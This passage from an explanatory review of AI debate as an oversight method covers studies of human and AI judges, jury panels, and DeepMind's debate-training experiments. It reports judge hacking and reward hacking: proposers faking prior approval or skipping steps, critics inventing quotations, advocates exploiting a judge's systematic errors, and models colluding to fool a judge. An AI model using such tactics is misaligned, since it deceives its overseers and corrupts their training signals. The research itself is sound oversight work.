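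Nobody knows the right answer to these cases, so the stronger advocate may have won because it gave better reasons. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had each of two advocates compete against itself. One version had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, and the other had only the facts and the legal question. The version with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates of 51% to 68%. Legal content therefore made some difference, but only one result was significant on its own.

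Two law graduates also read 180 pairs of arguments and chose from each pair the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, little more than expected by chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The AI judges evidently responded to some features of the arguments that the graduates did not consider important.

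## Whether people or AI models are the better judges

Irving and colleagues designed debate for a human judge, and much of its promise is that people could use it to supervise AI. Most working systems use a model as the judge because models are cheaper and faster. One judge may be better than another because it already knew more of the answers and so gives more correct verdicts, or because it learns more from the debate despite knowing less at the start. If the advocates know more than any available judge, the judge's ability to learn from the debate matters most.

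In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, judges could not see the story being debated. People were more accurate than models in every format, but debate helped both equally. Two later studies used questions about the real world, so judges could draw on their own knowledge and beliefs. Some AI judges did better than people in one of these studies, while in the other, debate helped people but few of the models.

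### Disputed claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already held firm views. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 68 judges, half with views close to the scientific consensus and half with sceptical views.

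Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence score before and after three rounds of argument, and could question the speakers. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had relevant sources to cite. The table shows accuracy before and after 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
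| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. The paper's larger figure for mainstream judges, 15.2 points, is the gap between their final scores in debate and in consultancy. About half of that gap arises because consultancy made these judges less accurate. For sceptical judges, the difference between the two formats was not statistically significant.

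Consultancy did the most harm when a judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Judges kept the right answer in only 49.3% of those sessions. Their confidence was also a poorer guide to the right answer in consultancy than in debate. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 in debate and 0.335 in consultancy, so their consultancy score was worse than if they had always said 50%.

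Rahman and colleagues then used AI models as judges. They gave some a persona copied from a human participant, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters knew | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters did not know | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

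The personas made GPT-4o more accurate but did not make it judge debates more like the people it imitated. Its verdicts matched theirs 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Two judges who were right 70.1% and 78.5% of the time, and whose errors were independent, would agree on about 61.5% of claims (0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215). The personas are therefore weak substitutes for real participants, and the reason they raised accuracy is unclear.

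GPT-4o also played the debaters, so its results do not show how well a model can supervise a stronger one. Some of its accuracy may come from what it learned about COVID-19 in training.

### Little-known science and technology

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which few people have firm views, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. For each of ten topics, they wrote one true and one false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements that fitted them. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is more likely to believe that in the 1970s the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight. The true statement is that it banned such flights, which held back an existing market. In the debate on this claim, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other replied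 that a government cannot ban something that does not exist.

Of the 507 participants, 92 read a debate and then judged the same claim again. Nineteen changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four from right to wrong, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). Accuracy among those who began with the false general belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so they were still wrong more often than right. Overall, 53 of the 92 (57.6%) were right after the debate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 68%. Because that range includes 50%, the experiment is good evidence that debate improved people's judgments, but not that it made them more accurate than chance.

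Consultancy did not make its 80 participants more accurate, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The difference between the debate and consultancy groups' final scores could be due to chance, although the debate group had started ten points lower.

Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The paper suggests that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims, but the result was not statistically significant, and the questions before and after were different. It also notes that the final score was close to that of people who judged the debated claim, but the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to show that the scores are equal.

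The researchers also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from eight models. The table shows how the models did without instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 |
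| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. People gained the most from debate, but the five larger models all still scored more than 20 points higher than people afterward.

The order of the arguments explains much of the small models' decline. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. In the same team's 2025 study of sequential debates, the AI judge usually favoured the second speaker, so a developer cannot assume which position a new judge will favour.

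### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Rahman and colleagues compare the final accuracy of different judges, whereas Carro and colleagues focus on how much each judge changed. On the measures they share, the studies mostly agree. In both, people became more accurate after debate, and models without special instructions, except Gemma, ended up at least as accurate as people.

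A judge that starts out more accurate has less room to improve. Initially, GPT-5.2 got only 15% of its answers wrong, compared with 59% for people. GPT-5.2 corrected 13 of its 30 mistakes (43%), and people corrected 19 of 54 (35%). By that measure, GPT-5.2, the best model, benefited from debate at least as much as people did. Claude Sonnet 4 did not, because it corrected five mistakes but abandoned 17 right answers.

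Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief, to create judges with more mistakes to correct. The table shows the judges that began with the false belief.

| Judge with the false belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
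| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

GPT-5.2 gained the most of any model when it had no planted belief, but lost the most in this table. The loss is more likely due to following instructions than to failing to understand the arguments. The researchers told each judge to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that models may have found these instructions contradictory. People with a mistaken belief were not told to keep it, so this comparison cannot show that models are harder to persuade.

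The personas in the COVID-19 study probably restricted the judge less than the planted beliefs in the later study did. A persona that distrusts vaccines can still assess a claim about masks correctly, so GPT-4o could use much of its knowledge. In the later study, the false general belief directly implied the false specific answer. Models chose the specific statement that fitted their planted belief 87% of the time before the debate, while people's general and specific beliefs matched 67% of the time.

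Models also have biases that nobody planted. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that in fact-checking, essay scoring and debate judging, AI judges gave a bare assertion they agreed with a higher score than a well-made argument for the opposite view. People have a similar weakness, which *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) treats as an obstacle to supervising models more capable than their evaluators. But people and models do not share every bias. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) describes research by Posner and Saran in which sympathy for a party swayed GPT-4o less than it swayed real judges.

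Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the advocates are moderately more capable than the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in capability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit much from its arguments, and the small models may be too weak to follow them. They call this explanation tentative because they did not vary the capability gap directly. Elasky and colleagues also found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability. But people presumably knew the least about these topics and still gained the most, so a judge can know little about a topic and still be able to evaluate arguments about it.

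An AI judge can give the wrong verdict even when a debater argues well. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge did not use that information. Newer models reason better, so such errors may now be less common.

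An AI judge can gain more from a debate when the advocates have facts that it lacks, as in the experiments with hidden stories. In the study of little-known science, most of the facts were probably already in the models' training data. A developer checking whether a model can judge debates should therefore test it on questions it cannot answer alone, without telling it what to believe.

### Panels of people

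Several judges might be more reliable than one. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, asks whether it would help to pool people's verdicts, give confident people more weight, or let people talk before they decide, and Carro and colleagues tried all three.

In a vote weighted by confidence, a judge who is 90% confident can outvote two who are each 40% confident, because 90 is more than 40 + 40. The weighting helps only if confident judges are more often right. After reading a debate, people in this study were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Confidence did not predict accuracy in this way for the detective stories that Liu and colleagues used.

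After the experiments, the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 voting panels of three and calculated how each panel would have voted. With weighted voting, the number of panels that chose the right answer rose from 33 (45.8%) before the debate to 47 (65.3%) after it. With a simple majority, it rose from 31 (43.1%) to 45 (62.5%). Both gains were statistically significant.

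These figures combine the effect of reading a debate with the effect of voting. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individual readers finished with 54.3% to 63.0% accuracy. If three people are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, so the panels did about as well as expected in theory. But with only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the study does not establish that a panel beats an individual. Weighting the votes changed the result by only two groups.

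Discussion did not improve accuracy in another experiment, in which 127 people read a debate and then talked in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When each person instead talked with two AI models, one on each side, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

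### Panels of models

The AI panels had three or seven members with planted beliefs. A narrow majority held the true general belief in half the panels and the false one in the other half. Uniform panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Mixed panels drew on five models, and each judge had a different demographic persona.

| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
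| Three copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | No discussion |
| Three copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | No discussion |
| Three copies, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, required to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven mixed judges, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The figures for panels with free discussion are based on individual judges' answers, while those in the other rows are based on group decisions. Neither form of voting brought a significant gain. Requiring agreement made the panels significantly less accurate than they had been just before the discussion.

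The planted beliefs largely determined the votes. After the debate, panels of three were right 95.5% of the time when the majority held the true belief and 12.1% when it held the false one. The average was near 50% because there were equal numbers of both kinds of panel. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how a jury of ordinary models would vote, but it shows that voting cannot remove an error that most jurors share. Adding four more copies of the same model did not help either. Yang, Hou and Yang found that the errors of AI judges are strongly correlated, which suggests the same limit on voting.

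Discussion mostly led judges to conform. In panels of three copies of a model, judges who disagreed with the majority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Judges in the minority who had been told the true belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those told the false belief switched to the correct answer only 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may sometimes be more persuasive, which would challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The evidence is weak because the difference was not statistically significant on its own, and judges told the false belief may simply have followed their instructions more firmly.

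The pattern reversed in mixed panels of seven, where minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted one 27.8% of the time, a significant change from the uniform panels. The debate lowered the mixed panels' accuracy by three points and discussion then raised it by six, for a net gain of three points. The judges in these panels differed in both model and persona, so the experiment cannot show which difference helped. It also did not test a simple vote among mixed judges, which would have taken less computation than a discussion.

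AI models often disagree as judges, so a developer has to decide which to believe. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used an AI jury on 60 debates between models, and only 38.3% of its decisions were unanimous. Because no human experts had checked the verdicts, the researchers did not rely on them for their main findings.

### Diverse juries and systematic errors

If a judge's mistakes are random, the judge can answer the same question several times and most of the answers will be right, but a systematic mistake recurs each time. A debater trained to win could learn to steer debates towards it. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment and limited expertise among five bottlenecks in human supervision. In another 2026 paper, summarised by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors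 could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

Suppose a dishonest advocate can steer a debate to any of 1,000 final questions, and each of three jurors is wrong about 100 of them. If the jurors are copies of one model, they are all wrong about the same 100, so the majority is wrong about those 100 too. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about roughly 28 questions. If no two jurors share an error, the majority is always right.

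Even 28 questions may be enough for an advocate to win if it can find them. A jury can therefore have very high average accuracy and still be persuaded by a skilled liar. Carro and colleagues did not test this risk, because their debaters defended fixed statements and did not search for the jurors' weak points.

Another approach is to design the debate to tolerate some systematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. The critic may choose a rule that marks the judge's answers to at most a share ε of all questions as unreliable, and may replace those answers with any others. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. An argument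 that depends on a single answer would fail, because the critic could replace that answer.

The meaning of ε depends on which questions the researchers count. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate towards unusual questions within that 1%. A commenter raised the opposite problem, that a narrow subject may account for so few questions that the critic could replace every answer about it, and the proposer could then never defend a true claim on that subject. The share of errors is also hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers. One reply suggests having larger teams of experts spend more time on the same questions, which gives an estimate of ε when the extra effort produces more accurate answers.

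## Whether the judge holds up when advocates are trained to win

Most tests of debate use advocates that were not trained to win. The judge's task is much harder when its verdicts are used as training rewards, as Irving and colleagues planned, because over many thousands of debates the advocates can learn which arguments it misjudges.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model answers many questions, another scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking means earning high scores by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Judge hacking is one form of reward hacking.

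Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, but 95% of those written in one unusual style. If only one wrong answer in a thousand has that style, a test of the judge will probably miss the weakness. Once advocates have been trained to write every wrong answer in that style, the judge accepts 95% of them. In the example of the two clinics, a con agent might learn that the judge always accepts the objection that two groups of patients differ, and then raise it against sound plans too.

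A judge can fail quickly when the model it scores has no opponent. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model on grade-school maths problems with a small language model as the judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on new problems peaked early because the model had learned to use meaningless formatting to confuse the judge. Penalising large gradients, the signals a training program uses to change the model, largely prevented this, so debate is not the only possible remedy. Training with the penalty and a weaker judge gave the same result as training with a stronger judge and no penalty.

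### An early gain with hidden stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported a first success in 2024 in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. As in earlier experiments, the debaters could read a story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers first trained on people's verdicts because the original version was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

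During training, a debater wrote two versions of each speech. A program played out the rest of the debate from each version and recorded the judge's average confidence in that debater's side. If these averages were a and b, the model was trained to prefer the first version with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−7(a − b))). This probability is about 80% for averages of 70% and 50%, but about 53% for averages of 52% and 50%, so a small difference between two speeches had little effect on the model.

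The debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% before this training to 67% after it. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points over the same period, although no reward depended on the right answer. Consultants trained the same way also became more persuasive, but they did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start. Consultants quoted less and became repetitive, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, also judged the speeches. The debaters that won most often with the original judge also won most often with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what persuaded the original judge.

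Replies to the opponent added little to the judge's accuracy. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% with double consultancy, where neither speaker sees the other's arguments. Single-round debates, which leave no room for replies, did as well as two-round debates. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from better evidence for each answer.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a weak judge can supervise a strong advocate, because the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was far more capable than the debaters and its only disadvantage was not having the story. Since the debaters defended assigned answers, the researchers could measure whether the judge chose better, but not whether training taught a model to give better answers of its own. An earlier attempt at debate training, by Radhakrishnan in 2023, did not significantly increase judge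 accuracy.

### Selection as a stand-in for training

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so in 2026 Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting from a large pool of speeches. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model then estimated how likely each solution was to be right after reading the speeches about it.

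The researchers imitated a trained critic by favouring the critiques that most lowered the judge's estimate, and a trained proposer by favouring the solutions that kept the highest estimate after criticism. They controlled the pressure on each side by changing n, the number of random draws from which they kept the best. In a pool of N solutions, the one ranked r from the bottom is selected with probability (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of selection after one draw and about an 18% chance after ten.

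The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater on 28 programming problems, formal proofs and ARC puzzles. When the proposer faced the judge alone, stronger selection improved accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems, the proposer won more often but its accuracy fell, which is the pattern of reward hacking. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

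The extra speeches also use more computation, so the researchers gave a proposer without a critic the same number of tokens for its own reasoning. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on the proofs.

Selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference to accuracy. An ordinary critic provided most of the benefit. If the same happened in real training, it would be a problem for the theory behind debate, which relies on both sides improving together. However, the estimates became noisier as the researchers selected critiques more strictly, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The questions may also have been too easy for a stronger critic to matter.

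Selection also differs from training in ways that probably hide some judge hacking. It can only choose speeches that the untrained model might have written anyway, and finding a trick that works on one question doesn't make the model more likely to use it on the next. The judge in these experiments gave its verdict without reasoning first. The debaters had no private reasoning, so critics often listed several false errors before they found a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

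### Google DeepMind's training experiment

For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), a Google DeepMind team including Zachary Kenton trained a much more capable model. A proposer, which the paper calls the generator, solves a mathematics problem, and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. The same model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, plays both roles. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays unchanged. The problems resemble those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. On its own, the judge solves 66.7% of the problems set aside for testing. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

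The judge decides eight separate times whether the proposer's final answer in a debate is right. The proposer's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it receives 6/8 = 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A better critique that cut the favourable verdicts to two would reverse these rewards. Averaging eight verdicts makes the reward depend less on chance.

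The program trains both roles at once. It picks one turn of a debate at random, has the model write several versions of that turn, and continues the debate from each version to a verdict. Training then makes the model more likely to write the versions that led to higher rewards. The rewards don't depend on the correct answers to the problems, which the team used only to measure progress.

For comparison, the team trained one version of the model with no critic and another by checking its final answers against the correct ones.

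| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program compares the answer with the correct one | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The team acknowledges that its statistical test overstates how certain this gain is, because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

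The researchers put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell, whereas with a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. A developer whose task has no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop, so a method that stays near its best level is more useful to them than one with a slightly higher peak.

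### Measuring a failing judge

The team measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. If the judge accepts p right and q wrong solutions, and rejects s right and t wrong ones, then MCC = (pt − qs) / √((p + q)(p + s)(t + q)(t + s)).

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and training then teaches the proposer to make its wrong solutions more convincing without solving any more problems:

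| Stage | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.58 |
| After | 74 of 75 | 22 of 25 | 0.96 | 77% | 0.24 |

The proposer's reward rises although it has learned no mathematics. The judge's accuracy drops by only eight percentage points because most solutions are correct, but its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) falls by more than half. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge's MCC declined steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

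Without a critic, the proposer learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and write as if someone had already approved its solution. This last habit appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer still relied on mathematical shortcuts, but the other habits were uncommon.

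When the model was trained on a fifth of the problems and rewarded for correct answers, it did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The gap was smaller when it was rewarded by the judge. The researchers suggest that judge hacking spreads easily because a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every problem, whereas each problem may need different mathematics. A trick learned on a few problems can therefore work on many others. Selecting speeches one question at a time cannot reproduce this effect.

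Part of debate's stability may come from slower training. When the team trained two roles, it made each change to the model smaller by cutting the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. Smaller changes could delay judge hacking even if the critiques had no effect. This objection applies less to the results with a weaker judge, because two of the formats compared there involve a critic.

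### A weaker judge and an extra speech

To make the judge more dependent on the debate, the researchers switched off its reasoning and limited its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, its verdicts quickly got worse. A critique slowed the decline, and a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. The proposer was also least accurate without a critic and most accurate with the rebuttal. With the rebuttal, it was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal had not helped.

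Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference in debates between untrained models, but left open whether they might matter in training. The DeepMind result suggests that they can, at least when the judge is weak. Critics trained against the weakened judge learned to bluff, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. A rebuttal lets the proposer point out invented quotations. The judge also paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal.

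The rebuttals fell short of what the researchers had hoped for, because proposers learned to accuse the critic and use emphatic formatting. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from one side's rhetoric cancelling out the other's. The researchers call the result a tentative reason for optimism about longer debates.

### Rewards outweigh instructions

In the main experiments, the critic was instructed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded, because every verdict for the proposer reduced its reward. A critic instructed to present the strongest evidence against every solution behaved the same way after training.

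This weakens the case for a critic that is free to agree, because the fact that it objects may no longer be evidence that the answer is wrong. Under a reward of 1 − r, the critic is rewarded for every successful objection, even when the answer is right, so it gradually becomes an advocate with an assigned side. A developer who wants to keep the critic honest would have to reward it for something other than winning.

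The same pressure can correct bad behaviour. The researchers told the proposer to hide a mistake in its solution and reach a wrong answer. It complied at first, but training brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak, since right answers were easier to defend. With the weakened judge, this happened even when the researchers also told the critic to mislead. The team considers this a mild test, because a model that learned deceptive habits in earlier training may be harder to change than one following an instruction.

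The team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explains why they can accept a dishonest critic. After training, the critic is no longer used, and users receive only the proposer's first answer. The post compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. If solutions become more accurate, the critic has served its purpose, even if some of its objections were false.

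A separate experiment tested whether critics could do better if rewarded for the truth. The team kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic using correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. The critic can therefore classify a solution correctly and still fail to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts are too erratic to learn from or because the judge seldom changes its initial assessment.

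The DeepMind team and Arcadia Alignment disagree about whether the critic has to learn. In preliminary DeepMind runs, critics that did not learn along with the proposer gave results similar to or worse than having no critic. In Arcadia's tests, an ordinary critic was enough. The difference may come from how strongly the proposer was optimized. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions may not be enough to defeat a fixed critic, while a long training run can expose its weaknesses, just as it can expose a fixed judge's. The DeepMind paper gives few details of these runs, so this explanation needs a direct test.

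### Limits on the length of critiques

The critic has an advantage because it writes after seeing the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any objection. In preliminary DeepMind experiments, critiques grew much longer during training and the critic soon won almost every debate, after which the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers attribute the longer critiques and the critic's wins to the judge's preference for longer arguments.

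If the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions both earn a reward of 0, so the proposer can't learn to favour the right ones. The team restored the balance between critic and proposer by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, although critics allowed 150 words became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

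The researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless rules restrict the players. A word limit removes one way to exploit the judge but leaves others that the critics also used, such as bold type and exaggerated language. A critic may also need more than the 150 words allowed to explain a subtle error. The researchers suggest looking for other rules, clearer instructions for the judge, or judges strong enough to handle longer critiques.

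Other changes that might have made the judge's task easier did not work. When the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, the proposer learned to exploit it faster than when the judge read a single solution. When the proposer had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster, possibly because the format took some of the model's effort away from the mathematics.

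### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time, with less reassuring results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that their proposer became more accurate, but their critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

The proposer's accuracy can improve even when the judge is failing, as long as right solutions still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose a critic becomes so aggressive that the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge rejects four out of five right solutions, so its verdicts are almost useless to anyone who needs to know whether a particular solution is right. But a right solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training can continue to favour it. If the critic drove both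 acceptance rates down to 5%, the proposer would have nothing left to learn from.

Judge hacking may harm training less when the critic does it than when the proposer does. If the proposer exploits the judge, its wrong answers earn as much reward as right ones, so it no longer has an incentive to solve the problem. A critic that exploits the judge lowers the rewards for both right and wrong answers, which does serious damage only when the difference between those rewards disappears.

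The two studies used problems of different difficulty. Wells and colleagues used MATH, an older collection that their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had largely mastered before training began. They limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind team used harder problems and a more capable model, which did not need such a limit.

Easy problems give a critic few real errors to find. If 90% of solutions are right and the judge is accurate, an honest critic can win only one debate in ten, which gives it a strong incentive to attack sound solutions. If 70% are right, it can win three in ten. A short limit on reasoning may also make the remaining errors harder to locate, so that using emphatic language becomes an easier way to win than finding them.

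These differences could explain why the judge held up better in the DeepMind experiment, but the studies also used different models and training methods, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. DeepMind's critics also overwhelmed the judge before the team limited the length of their critiques, so the two results are closer than they first appear.

### What mathematics leaves open

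The researchers could measure judge hacking in mathematics because they could compare every verdict with a known answer. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for debate, because a critic can point to a line where the algebra fails and the judge can check it. The judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound when the debate is about the quality of an essay or the direction of a research project.

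The mathematics problems were in one respect harder to judge than necessary, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. Even after finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have had to solve the problem to know which advocate should win.

A developer without an answer key could still notice some failures from the verdicts alone, such as a critic that wins nearly every debate. A proposer that slowly learns to mislead the judge is harder to spot because its rising rewards look exactly like progress. Salimi and colleagues encountered judge hacking when they trained a model to propose research ideas, even though their judge could compare each idea with a published abstract.

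For subjective tasks, the DeepMind team proposes training small models with a small judge and measuring the results with a more powerful model that is not used in training. This would reveal mistakes that the stronger model recognises but miss any that both models share, which may be many if their training is similar. The judge and debaters in the DeepMind experiment also had similar designs and training data, so their debates may not show how well a person would judge arguments from a far more capable AI.

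Debate training also needs both sides to try to win. The DeepMind post warns that two already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. It therefore proposes starting debate training before models learn to cooperate this way, while the reward still gives each side a reason to expose the other.

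## Whether a judge can choose between ideas that have no answer key

A research proposal, a business plan or a moral dilemma usually has no known answer, unlike the mathematics problems in the DeepMind experiment. In the example of the two clinics, there is no way to look up whether testing reminders is a better use of six weeks than testing longer opening hours, although anyone can check whether the south clinic added evening hours in March.

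### Substitutes for a right answer

To score verdicts on such questions, researchers mostly use expert preference, later success or consistency in place of a right answer.

Using expert preference to measure quality assumes that experienced people recognise a good idea. But experts disagree, which limits what a judge's agreement with them can show. Suppose one of two proposals is better, and each expert picks it 70% of the time, with independent errors. Two experts then agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs, and a judge that is always right matches any one expert only 70% of the time. Experts can also favour the same fashionable ideas, and a judge that shares their taste would score well even where they are all wrong.

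An idea's later success can be measured by citations, acceptance by a conference, or results when the idea is carried out. Citations take years to accumulate and depend on a topic's popularity as well as the idea's quality. A model may also remember which published papers succeeded. Carrying out ideas comes closest to an answer key. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, and scored the methods on public safety benchmarks. This works only where a benchmark measures the goal, and a good idea can still fail because of poor execution.

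A judge needs no outside information to be consistent. It should reach the same verdict whichever proposal comes first, and it should apply the same standards to every pair. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that models change their standards from one pair to the next. Having the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair substantially reduced the problem.

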